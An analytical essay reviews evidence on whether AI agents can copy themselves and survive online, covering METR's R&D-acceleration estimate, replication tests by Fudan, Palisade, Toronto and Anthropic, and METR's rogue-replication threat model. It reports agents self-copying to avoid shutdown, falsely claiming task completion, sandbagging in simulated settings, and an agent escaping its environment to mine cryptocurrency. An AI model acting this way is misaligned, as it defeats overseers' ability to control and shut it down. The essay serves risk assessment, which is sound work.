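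Results from early 2026 did not clearly show a further acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50 per cent success, but well within the margin of error. At 80 per cent success, it was on or slightly below the trend.

In November, however, METR reported that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free AI usage for the analysis.

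METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported for its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes unreleased models.

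The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that METR analysed the scores in the right way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

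Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that this evidence was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a respectable reason, but readers still have to take METR's word for the causes of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not among them, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff did not entirely agree, even with full access.

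The public part of the data also fits a less dramatic pattern. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump at Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger family of models, followed by a line about 1.6 times as steep as before. The distinction matters for a forecast because a one-time jump doesn't speed up later progress, as a steeper line does. dprkay guesses that the rate is about double now but was nearer 1.5 times the earlier rate for much of 2026. He adds that the pattern could be noise, given how wide the error bars are.

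Anthropic has been more cautious in public than METR. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had already passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Days after METR's study appeared, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold in its safety policy for accelerating AI research. thezvi disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Whether the figure is 1.9 or 2 affects what the company has promised to do, but a forecaster of replication can ignore that difference and focus on the one between 1.1 and 2.9.

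### Could the acceleration feed itself?

If AI is already speeding up AI development, better models could speed it up further, and a straight-line extrapolation would give dates that are too late. Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI has sped up this work in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

Cotra models a system's capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rate of capability is the sum of the two growth rates. Suppose compute and software each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

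Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and the compute grows no faster than before, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding it up two to three times then requires four to nine times as much research labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the requirement to around ten times as much. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence, so they add little support to Cotra's figure.

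Kwa (2026), also of METR, starts from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged each day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, he concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His figure of more than two is compatible with a figure of about ten, but the two are far apart.

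Cotra's main conclusion is that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her model also includes reasons this might not happen, since ideas get harder to find and experiments need hardware. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this result, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

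Even a modest acceleration would change the result of the worked example. If Anthropic's pace doubled and the time horizon moved with the index, the 89-day doubling time would become about 45 days, and the horizon would have reached 167 hours in July 2026. METR's tasks are too short to show whether it did. The end-2026 projection is less affected, because it concerns small models that mostly come from other companies. Acceleration at Anthropic would affect them only indirectly, for instance if their developers trained them on the output of stronger models.

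### Why good steps need not make a good whole

Even if the trend holds and a small model reaches GLM-5.2's score on time, its success rates on the separate steps still multiply, as in the earlier eight-step example, so the outcome depends heavily on each step's reliability. With ten steps and independent failures, an agent that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time completes all ten in 60 per cent of attempts. At 80 per cent per step, it completes all ten in 11 per cent. Anthropic's small models likewise managed the separate steps but struggled to complete all of them.

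The same multiplication can make replication arrive abruptly. Raising the success rate on each step from 80 to 95 per cent would look ordinary on a benchmark chart, but it makes success on the whole sequence more than five times as likely. Someone who tested only complete runs might see almost no successes for years and then a rapid rise, even though the underlying skill had improved smoothly.

An average can also hide a weak step. If a task has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, a model will complete it 35 per cent of the time. If nine steps have a 99 per cent chance and one has a 10 per cent chance, the average is almost the same, but the model will complete the task only 9 per cent of the time. The AI Security Institute found similar unevenness in the leading models, which were consistently good at obtaining computing power but struggled to replicate onto it. A general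 score such as the ECI cannot show which step a particular model will fail.

Retries can greatly improve an agent's chance of success. If the agent gets three independent tries at each step, its chance of completing a step rises from 80 per cent to 99 per cent, and its chance of completing all ten rises from 11 per cent to 92 per cent. But the agent has to notice that a step has failed, and the failure must not spoil the next try, as it might if a few wrong passwords lock an account or a clumsy break-in alerts an administrator.

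Repeated attempts may also fail for the same reason. If half of the failures at each step come from obstacles that the model can never pass, unlimited retries raise the success rate only to 90 per cent for each step and 35 per cent for the whole sequence. A model's success rate on single attempts does not distinguish these failures from those due to chance.

Shared causes have the opposite effect when they link different steps. If all ten steps fail 20 per cent of the time because the agent sometimes misunderstands its instructions at the outset, each run either fails at every step or succeeds at every step, and the agent completes the sequence in 80 per cent of attempts. Multiplying the ten success rates gives 11 per cent, which would be right only if the failures were unrelated.

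METR's time horizons suggest that failures cluster in particular tasks. If Claude Opus 4.6 ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80 per cent horizon of nearly four hours. METR's figure is 1 hour 10 minutes, so the model fails more short tasks than it would under a constant risk. It seems to fail some tasks whatever their length, but it can work on others for a long time. Under a constant risk, it would have about one chance in 15,000 of completing the 167-hour job, compared with 17 per cent on the fitted curve. The data favour the fitted curve within the range that METR has tested, but 167 hours is far outside that range.

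A replicating system does not need to succeed at every target. An agent that completes the sequence 11 per cent of the time and tries 20 machines has a 90 per cent chance of making at least one copy, if the machines fail independently. The chance is lower if failures share a cause, such as a security update on all 20 machines that could block every attempt. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, discusses a worm with about a 37 per cent chance of completing a full attack. Its designers credit it with "operational resilience" even though individual attempts are fragile.

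## What tests of AI self-copying have found

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have directly tested whether AI agents can copy themselves. The early tests measured the separate steps, and from December 2024 some researchers had agents attempt the whole sequence. Success rates range from zero to 90 per cent, largely because the tasks differ widely, so a rate means little without its test conditions.

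### The separate steps

In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues at METR built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and had each attempt 12 tasks once. They chose tasks easier than replication, so failing them was strong evidence that an agent could not replicate, though passing them would have proved little. They provided login details for most tasks because the agents often failed to open accounts themselves.

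The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, and the best agent completed four tasks. All four agents found a password stored on a disk. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. The task closest to replication was installing the model GPT-J on a rented server, and the best attempt got as far as starting the server and downloading relevant code.

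The agents could usually propose a plausible plan, but they failed when something went wrong. They repeated commands that had already failed, blamed their login details for a mistake in the code, or made up results. One agent had to make sure that its own program would restart after a crash. It issued a command that would have killed the program if the program had been running on that machine.

This is good evidence that the agents of 2023 could not replicate, but Kinniment and colleagues warned that it gave little assurance about the next generation of models, such as those trained with 100 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). They thought developers would have to test such models during training. Faults like repetition can be sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and a little extra training can help in unexpected ways. For example, the released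 version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be helpful and harmless, which has no obvious connection to replication. The warning described what METR's tests could not rule out, so it should not count as a failed forecast if the next models also fell short.

In April 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that no model could yet perform every component in *RepliBench*, which tests the steps of self-replication with 86 tasks in 20 families. The strongest model scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in 9.

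Those scores make the models look more reliable than they are, because the institute counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of independent attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That measure is relevant for an agent that can retry without consequences, but an agent with a single chance at a well-guarded server would do far worse.

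The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as navigating a cloud company's website and choosing a suitable computer to rent. They failed the identity check completely, though the institute expected this to improve as image generators got better. They also had trouble getting weights past realistic defences and setting up an agent that would keep running. One family of tasks, Recursive Replication, comes close to testing the whole sequence. The agent has to install a set of weights and an agent program on other computers in a network, and the copy has to be able to do the same. The models struggled with these tasks too.

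Models may have failed some tasks that they were able to do. The institute's researchers saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. A model that avoided a task it could do got the same score as one that couldn't do it.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute found that success on its replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It still considered models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Both findings can be true because models can do well on average and still be weak at a necessary step. Success rates are also hard to compare across sets of tests because the tasks differ. METR's agents completed 19 per cent of their runs in 2023, while the institute's figure for about the same time was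 under 5 per cent.

### Copying onto a prepared machine

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in an unreviewed paper that AI had passed the "red line" of self-replication. They told two open-weight models to copy themselves, in ten trials each. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B made a separate, working copy in five trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in nine. BGR notes that the models were following instructions, so the result shows that they could copy themselves, not that they wanted to escape.

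Ten trials can show that something is possible, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it happens. Five successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

The Fudan team then expanded its tests to 32 models, all using the same scaffold, and found that 11 of the resulting systems could replicate (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Without being told how, the agent had to get access to a target device, transfer its weights and code, install and start the model, and start the agent program. The researchers counted a trial as a success only if both the model and the agent program were running on the target and answered queries.

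Pan and colleagues require a copy to have the same functions as the original and to be able to survive without it. They therefore mainly chose open-weight models, since a company could stop every copy that relied on its servers.

The definition is lenient about where the copy goes. The target was a Docker container on a physical server that the agent already had legitimate access to. The weights were available, the machine could run them, and nobody was guarding it. The remaining work is roughly what a system administrator does with an installation guide, and a short script written for that machine could also do it. An agent can adapt better than the script when something unexpected happens. In these trials, the agents explored the machine, worked out what they themselves consisted of, and found and installed missing software. Some killed other processes that were in the way.

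This evidence supports the claim that AI can complete a replication sequence in a laboratory, but the sequence starts after someone has solved most of the hard problems. The time limit was two hours for models with more than 70 billion parameters. Replicating on the open internet would presumably take much longer.

The result also seems to conflict with tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind around the same time, in which stronger models could do only a few of the important sub-tasks. Pan and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to the scaffolds. Their scaffold has the model write down what it still lacks and plan three steps ahead, but the companies released too few details of their own scaffolds for anyone to repeat the tests. Pan and colleagues also argue that their task covers the same kinds of ability as the companies' tasks. It could still be easier, which seems at least as likely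 an explanation as a better scaffold.

Success rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. Only models that averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general ability, replicated. This is some evidence for the premise, discussed in the previous section, that a known level of general ability is enough for replication, at least on an easy version of the task. The exact threshold is doubtful because some of the 21 systems that appeared unable to replicate may be able to do so occasionally. A system with a true success rate of 10 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row.

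Pan and colleagues also tested harder scenarios. In one, an agent working on an unrelated task found evidence that people intended to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself to another device without being told to. Other agents adapted to devices with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space. Because the researchers designed these situations for the tests, the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

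### Breaking in first

In the Palisade Research experiments of May 2026, by Air and colleagues, the agent had to break into a server before it could install anything there, a step the Fudan tests had left out. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in installing Qwen on deliberately vulnerable servers in 81 per cent of attempts, and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent.

The most widely quoted result, a rise in the success rate from 6 to 81 per cent within a year, compares Anthropic's models with each other. In Live Science, Casanova-Mazet attributes the rise to "Anthropic's frontier models" and gives a separate one for OpenAI's, from 0 to 33 per cent. Live in the Future likewise describes the 6 per cent model as Anthropic's previous flagship. The figure is easy to misread because 6 per cent is also the bottom of the range for Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The website corsummit gives that range as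 6 to 19 per cent just before it mentions the jump to 81. It also says that the models copied their own weights, which is wrong for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Success rates multiply across steps, so a rise from 6 to 81 per cent takes a much smaller change in the reliability of each step. If the test's eight milestones were equally hard and failures were independent, an agent that passed each milestone 70 per cent of the time would complete 6 per cent of its runs, and one that passed each 97 per cent of the time would complete about 80 per cent. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.4's 33 per cent corresponds to 87 per cent per milestone. The increase is real and matters to anyone defending a server, but it cannot continue at this rate because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Further progress on this test would mean succeeding against harder targets.

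In 2026, a group at the University of Toronto tested a worm on a more varied network, which included Linux machines, Windows machines and internet-of-things (IoT) devices (everyday appliances with a network connection). The worm exploited weaknesses that are common in real company networks, whereas each of Palisade's targets had a single, easily exploited flaw. Many devices are too weak to run a model, so they send their queries to hijacked machines with graphics processors, according to an overview by CleverHans, the group's lab.

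The expensive hardware is less of an obstacle here because only some of the infected machines need it. As with the television boxes, there would be far fewer copies of the model than infected machines. The machines that run the model give the worm free computing power, and it has no account that a company could close.

Outsiders cannot easily check the study. Scientific American reports that the researchers did not disclose which model they used, and according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, they also withheld some operational details because criminals could misuse them. Withholding those details is sensible, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the experiment exactly. Live Science's article on the worm says the work has not been peer-reviewed. David Lie, a professor at the researchers' university who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up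 call" that should lead to countermeasures.

The Toronto group concluded that self-sustaining AI threats are no longer theoretical. Their experiment supports this if "self-sustaining" means the worm supplies its own computing power. But the experiment took place in an isolated network, so it does not show that the worm could keep running on the internet while people tried to remove it.

### Anthropic's experiments of October 2026

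The Palisade test depended on finding servers with powerful chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether replication was possible without such servers. They tested the installation step and the whole sequence separately.

For the installation step, the researchers had Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, start inference on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight. Tom's Hardware reports that the hardware ranged from small Jetson Nano boards and Apple computers to a Google TPU and an AMD server chip. This step is hard to automate with a fixed script because each machine may need different drivers or library versions, and a model that fits in one machine's memory may crash another. An agent can read the error message and try something else. If it can do this reliably, one piece of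 malware could spread to devices that its designers had never seen.

The result is less impressive as an example of self-copying because Qwen installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account on a Chinese financial news site. "Eight of nine" also counts types of hardware, not attempts. On its own, the small model succeeded in only 45 per cent of installation attempts.

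That rate rose when agents passed on what they had learned. If an agent failed or got stuck, the researchers' program started a new one and gave it the earlier agent's notes, error messages and attempted strategies. The researchers continued this for six generations without changing the model's weights. The success rate started at 45 per cent and ranged from 61 to 84 per cent after the first generation. Digital Trends reported only the rise from 45 to 84 per cent, which compares the starting point with the best result instead of the full range.

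Both articles compare the notes to Lamarckian evolution, the old theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The comparison fits in that later agents inherited notes that earlier ones had acquired. But as 华尔街见闻 describes the experiment, a new generation began when an agent got stuck, which is closer to a series of retries with shared notes than to copies spreading from machine to machine. Notes on one television box would probably help a great deal with another of the same model, and less with an unfamiliar oven.

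The researchers also let Qwen3.5-9B ask a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice. This made no difference, because the small model could not work out what to ask when it got into serious trouble. The result suggests that occasional access to a better model would not make a weak agent capable, although a design in which the stronger model takes charge might work.

A stronger model, GLM-5.2, controlled the agent in the test of the whole sequence. The researchers started the agent on one of the eight emulated devices, and it had to spread to the others through an access point that they had left without a password. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The model it set up on each device was again Llama 3.1 8B.

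Because the devices were left open, the test did not measure whether an agent could break into them. 华尔街见闻 justifies this by saying that other benchmarks have already shown AI can find targets and get into them. That is a reasonable case for focusing on the untested part, but a weak argument that an agent could do everything in one run, because the small models in the same study could do many of the steps but failed when they had to combine them.

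Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system project, and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at New York University, objected that what Anthropic demonstrated is not self-replication. They are right if replication requires a working copy that can also copy itself, because the Llama models on the eight devices were not copies of GLM-5.2 and could not continue without it. Tom's Hardware similarly concluded that Anthropic had shown a large model directing a simplified sequence from outside and small models setting up inference, but not a small model replicating on its own.

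Zhou and Freeman call their evaluations simplified, and according to Centrum.cz, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not publicly demonstrated a replicator spreading among real consumer devices. The objection therefore applies more to headlines about the study, and perhaps to its title, than to the experiments.

### What each test actually copied

The dispute over Anthropic's study also affects how to read the other tests. Pan and colleagues require that a copy be able to survive without the original. This is a good way to compare the tests, because if the copies depend on the original, someone could stop the spread by shutting down that one model.

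| Test | Model doing the work | Model installed | If the original model goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Open-weight models of many sizes | The same model | The copy keeps working |
| Air and colleagues, open-weight models | Qwen | The same model | The copy keeps working and can attack further machines |
| Air and colleagues, closed models | Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 | Qwen | Qwen continues, with a lower success rate |
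| Toronto worm | An undisclosed open-weight model | The same model, on machines that can run it | Other hijacked machines keep the worm running |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | The devices still have a model, but the spread stops |

The highest success rates after Fudan's easy test come from strong models installing something weaker than themselves. The rates for actual self-copying are lower.

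This may change if a developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. Such a model could install itself instead of Qwen without having to steal its weights. It would still need machines large enough to run it, which could be an obstacle. GLM-5.2's weights, which are public, take up more than a terabyte.

### Why the results for small models disagree

Anthropic found that no model of up to 30 billion parameters could reliably complete its sequence in October 2026. But a 14-billion-parameter model had copied itself in one of ten trials at Fudan more than a year earlier. In the Palisade experiments, corsummit reports, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts, the same rate as GPT-5.4. If the forecast had been that a model of this size would copy itself in some laboratory test by the end of 2026, it would have come true before Anthropic published it.

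These results could all be correct because the tests set different tasks. In the Fudan trials, the agent had to make one copy on a machine it could already use. In Palisade's, it had to break into one weak server that had the right chips. Anthropic's test left out the break-in but required an agent to reach eight devices in a single trial. If the devices form a chain and the agent gets one try at each, it needs a 97 per cent success rate per device to reach all eight in 80 per cent of trials. With a success rate of one in three per device, it would reach all eight about once in 6,500 trials. The required rate is lower if the agent can retry or if several infected devices can spread it at the same time.

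A small model can therefore be able to replicate but still be far from spreading. A laboratory that reports "successful self-replication" after a single copy has used a much easier test than one that requires a chain of copies, and the difference grows with the length of the chain. Air and colleagues ran only one chain, of three hops, so their result cannot show how often such chains break.

The small number of trials is another reason for caution. GLM-5.2 succeeded in four of five trials, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 28 per cent, although such a low rate is less plausible because the fifth trial missed only one device. A forecaster who uses GLM-5.2 as the standard small models must reach is relying on five trials in one artificial network.

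### What the tests leave out

The tests provide strong evidence that AI systems can do the separate steps of self-copying, and good evidence that some can complete the whole sequence in a laboratory. No test had a model steal its own weights from a real company and run them elsewhere. *RepliBench* includes simulated thefts, and the models struggled with the more realistic defences. The Fudan and Palisade agents that copied themselves used weights that anyone can download.

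None of the tests that covered the whole self-copying sequence required the copies to earn money, pay for their computers or stay hidden for weeks. The AI Security Institute tested some of these abilities, but only separately.

Live Science mentions an incident from outside planned tests, described in a December 2025 study. Researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. If the report is accurate, the agent acquired resources without being asked to, which is one part of what METR means by ARA. But mining cryptocurrency doesn't require an agent to copy itself, so the incident is not evidence that any AI has replicated in the wild.

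Testing survival on the open internet directly would be hard, because it would mean infecting strangers' computers with something that might not stop. The closest safe substitute is probably a large closed network with ordinary security and a team trying to find and remove the agent. When the AI Security Institute introduced *RepliBench*, it listed tests of the whole replication sequence in realistic security environments as future work, and said they are difficult to build because real systems are complex. Until somebody runs such a test, estimates of how long a replicating AI would last must rely on what researchers know about hardware, networks and ordinary malware.

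## Whether a self-copying system could survive on the open internet

No laboratory test has checked the fourth premise behind the dated forecasts, that a self-copying system can get the resources it needs and that its copies survive. Sceptics point to the size of the weights, the lack of suitable processors and the cost of renting them. These obstacles would slow such a system down but probably not stop it. Its survival would depend mostly on whether it made copies faster than people removed them.

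### The size of the weights

An ordinary worm is small enough to cross a network in moments, but a full language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Jeff Watkins, one of the experts Live Science interviewed about the Palisade experiments, said that moving that much data around a company's network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which the people monitoring the network might notice.

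How serious this obstacle is depends on the model's size. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, writes that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would take over four and a half days to transfer over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The 119-gigabyte Qwen model from the Palisade experiments would take a little over two and a half hours, and a 9-billion-parameter model about 12 minutes. Watkins has a strong case that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present, but his argument is much weaker for the models in Anthropic's end-2026 forecast, which have at most 30 billion parameters.

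Zhou and Freeman note that each new copy could also download the weights from a public website instead of receiving them from the previous victim's machine. In a household, a nine-gigabyte download looks much like a film download. The website then becomes a weak point, because its owner can delete the file or block suspicious requests, but a popular open-weight model will also be available elsewhere.

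Traffic is harder to hide when several devices share the work of running one model, because they have to exchange data for as long as the model is working. According to Tom's Hardware, this would make an infection very easy to detect. An internet provider that looked for it probably would detect it easily, but the owner of an infected television box might never know.

### Processors, and what a cheap box can do

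Most computers cannot run a useful model at an acceptable speed. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, describes prototype malware that used a language model already installed on the victim's machine, so it needed no outside server. The malware worked after some human help, but only on a powerful gaming desktop or a newer PC with a dedicated AI chip.

A worm can get around this by using the few strong machines to run the AI model for the weak ones, as the University of Toronto's worm does in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). It still has to find some machines with good processors.

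Anthropic tried the other approach, splitting a model among weak devices. Zhou and Freeman ran Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, on 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each ran a piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about one word fragment every two and a half seconds.

That is very slow for an agent, which may have to write a lot of text before it finishes a job. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of these boxes, setting up one new host (an infected machine) would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. It based the estimate on the number of tokens that models had needed to install inference software. At 0.39 tokens per second, the Gemma figures correspond to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. In the Palisade experiments, where each target had data-centre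 chips, a 27-billion-parameter model needed about 50 minutes per successful hop, according to The Decoder.

A full copy of the Gemma system needs 15 boxes. Making one would take 44 to 94 days if the model had to work out the installation afresh on every box. The model would presumably save the commands that worked and reuse them on identical boxes, which would be far quicker. But then a simple script would do most of the copying, and the model would matter only when the worm reached an unfamiliar device.

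The measured speed may also be optimistic, because Anthropic's boxes shared a local network, where messages arrive almost instantly. Few homes contain 15 television boxes, so a real group would have to be spread across many homes and would run more slowly.

A group like this is also fragile. If every box has a 10 per cent chance each day of being unplugged, cleaned or otherwise lost, the chance that all 15 last for 71 hours, Gemma's shortest set-up time, is below 1 per cent. If the daily chance of loss is 1 per cent, the chance that all 15 last is 64 per cent. The system could keep spare boxes with duplicate pieces of the model, but each working copy would then need more boxes.

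Tom's Hardware suggests a more practical design, in which conventional code does the routine work and a model handles only unexpected events. The design would remove most of the delay, and it resembles the dropper that Michael Bailey described to Engadget.

### A botnet of two million boxes

Anthropic also estimated what a very large network of such boxes could do. It modeled the network on Kimwolf, a real botnet of cheap Android devices that people run with ordinary malware. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts Kimwolf at more than 1.8 million devices, while Tom's Hardware gives a peak of over two million.

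Two million devices in groups of 15 would hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma. At 0.39 tokens per second each, the copies would produce about 52,000 tokens per second in total, which Anthropic equates with the output of about 40 H100 processors. At the prices quoted earlier, anyone could rent that many for $100 to $160 an hour.

This comparison supports Ciaran Martin's view that a small model on cheap televisions is no security crisis. Two million hijacked boxes provide very little computing power. Breaking into a single data-centre server with eight H100s would give the system a fifth as much computing power as the entire botnet.

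However, the devices in a botnet don't need to be intelligent to do damage. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) explains that operators use botnets to send spam, spread malware and flood companies with traffic. A handful of models could direct two million devices to do all of this. Martin's objection is therefore stronger against the idea of a superintelligence running on televisions than against that of a botnet that is hard to remove.

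Tom's Hardware adds that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours per device. That total is the combined work of all the hosts, and the elapsed time could be much shorter because each new host can help infect others. If the number of hosts doubled every 28 hours, one host would become two million in 21 doublings, or less than four weeks. A real worm would slow down well before then as it ran out of vulnerable devices.

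### Money, and METR's threat model

A system that does not steal its processors has to pay for them. Two H100s, enough to run the 119-gigabyte Qwen model, cost between $44,000 and $70,000 a year to rent. Each copy must earn that much to keep running, and more to pay for a second copy.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes how a population of AI agents might support itself financially. The scenario begins when a developer loses exclusive control of a capable model because someone steals, leaks or openly publishes the weights. Agents running on the model then make money, buy or steal processors, and use them to run more copies. They spread across many small, hidden clusters of computers so that the authorities cannot find them all. By the time they cause large-scale harm, they are numerous and hard to shut down.

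METR used business email compromise as an example of how the agents could make money. In this fraud, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to persuade a company to send a payment. METR estimated that if the agents captured 5 per cent of this criminal market, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Every $100 million would rent roughly 2,900 to 4,600 H100s for a year, around a hundred times the capacity of the television botnet. METR found no decisive barrier to the number of agents growing very large.

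The 5 per cent figure is an assumption about how well the agents would do, so the estimate shows that there is enough money to steal, but not that AI agents could steal it. The agents would compete with human criminals, who can run the same model once the weights are public and can also open bank accounts and meet people. Fraud investigators would presumably use AI too.

METR gave this threat lower priority than others despite its conclusion. A good argument for doing so is that a malicious person could cause much of the same harm earlier and with less capable AI. Air and colleagues similarly distinguish worms that people launch on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and write that such agents face additional barriers. Someone who launches a worm can supply the first server, some money and a list of targets. But the barriers for agents may fall, since small models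 are improving and a capable agent could run its copies on a cheaper model.

A system can also use fraud to get access to processors directly. Anthropic lists "a model that scams people for compute credits" as one form replication might take. These credits are prepaid time on a cloud company's machines. The system would then depend on an account that the company can close.

### Defended machines

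Futurism quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, comparing many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected the Palisade results to look much less alarming in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring. Bailey agrees that misbehaving agents will struggle against hardened devices.

Gregory Kurtzer of Rocky Linux objects that, besides leaving the target machines in Anthropic's experiment without a password, the researchers launched the agents with their own software and told them to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes.

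The agents got in without a password through the Android Debug Bridge, a connection that programmers use to control a device. On a standard Android device, someone has to turn this on in a developer menu and then approve the computer that connects. According to Centrum.cz, however, some of the cheap boxes that Kimwolf exploited came from the factory with the connection open. The experiment was therefore unrealistic for a well-made television but fairly realistic for a type of device that exists in the millions.

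AI would not necessarily add much against unsecured devices, because ordinary malware can take them over in seconds, as Kimwolf did on a huge scale. An AI worm would be more useful against devices that need a new method of attack. The Toronto worm worked out a separate strategy for each target, so patching one flaw would not have stopped it, whereas a patch can stop a worm such as WannaCry that relies on a fixed weakness. The Toronto worm still had to find some flaw on each machine, and a network with few flaws would have slowed it down.

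Bailey thinks the novelty is mostly economic. Mirai, a 2016 botnet, already ran on many kinds of router and camera, but a person had to prepare a version for each type of chip. AI might do that work instead, though he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. He thinks AI will "redistribute" the labour of building botnets without giving them new abilities. That could still matter a great deal to defenders, because if labour has limited the number of botnets, making it nearly free would produce more of them.

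He also notes that some worms change their code and behaviour to avoid detection, and says that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. This seems only partly right, because an agent can write different attack code for every machine without retraining. But its weight file stays the same, so a security program that recognises the file could find every copy unless the agent disguises it.

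### When copies outnumber removals

Zhou and Freeman write that "a replicator like this would be challenging to shut down" because it has no central point to switch off. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Global News much the same. After Palisade's test agent left copies in four countries, the researchers noted that shutting down such an agent outside a test would raise severe jurisdictional problems.

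Defenders can eliminate a population of self-copying AIs without a central switch if they remove hosts faster than the remaining ones make copies. Reliable replication therefore isn't enough to make shutting down servers ineffective, contrary to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI. Conversely, The Korea Times reports that Anthropic expects a slow network to keep growing if its devices infect enough additional machines.

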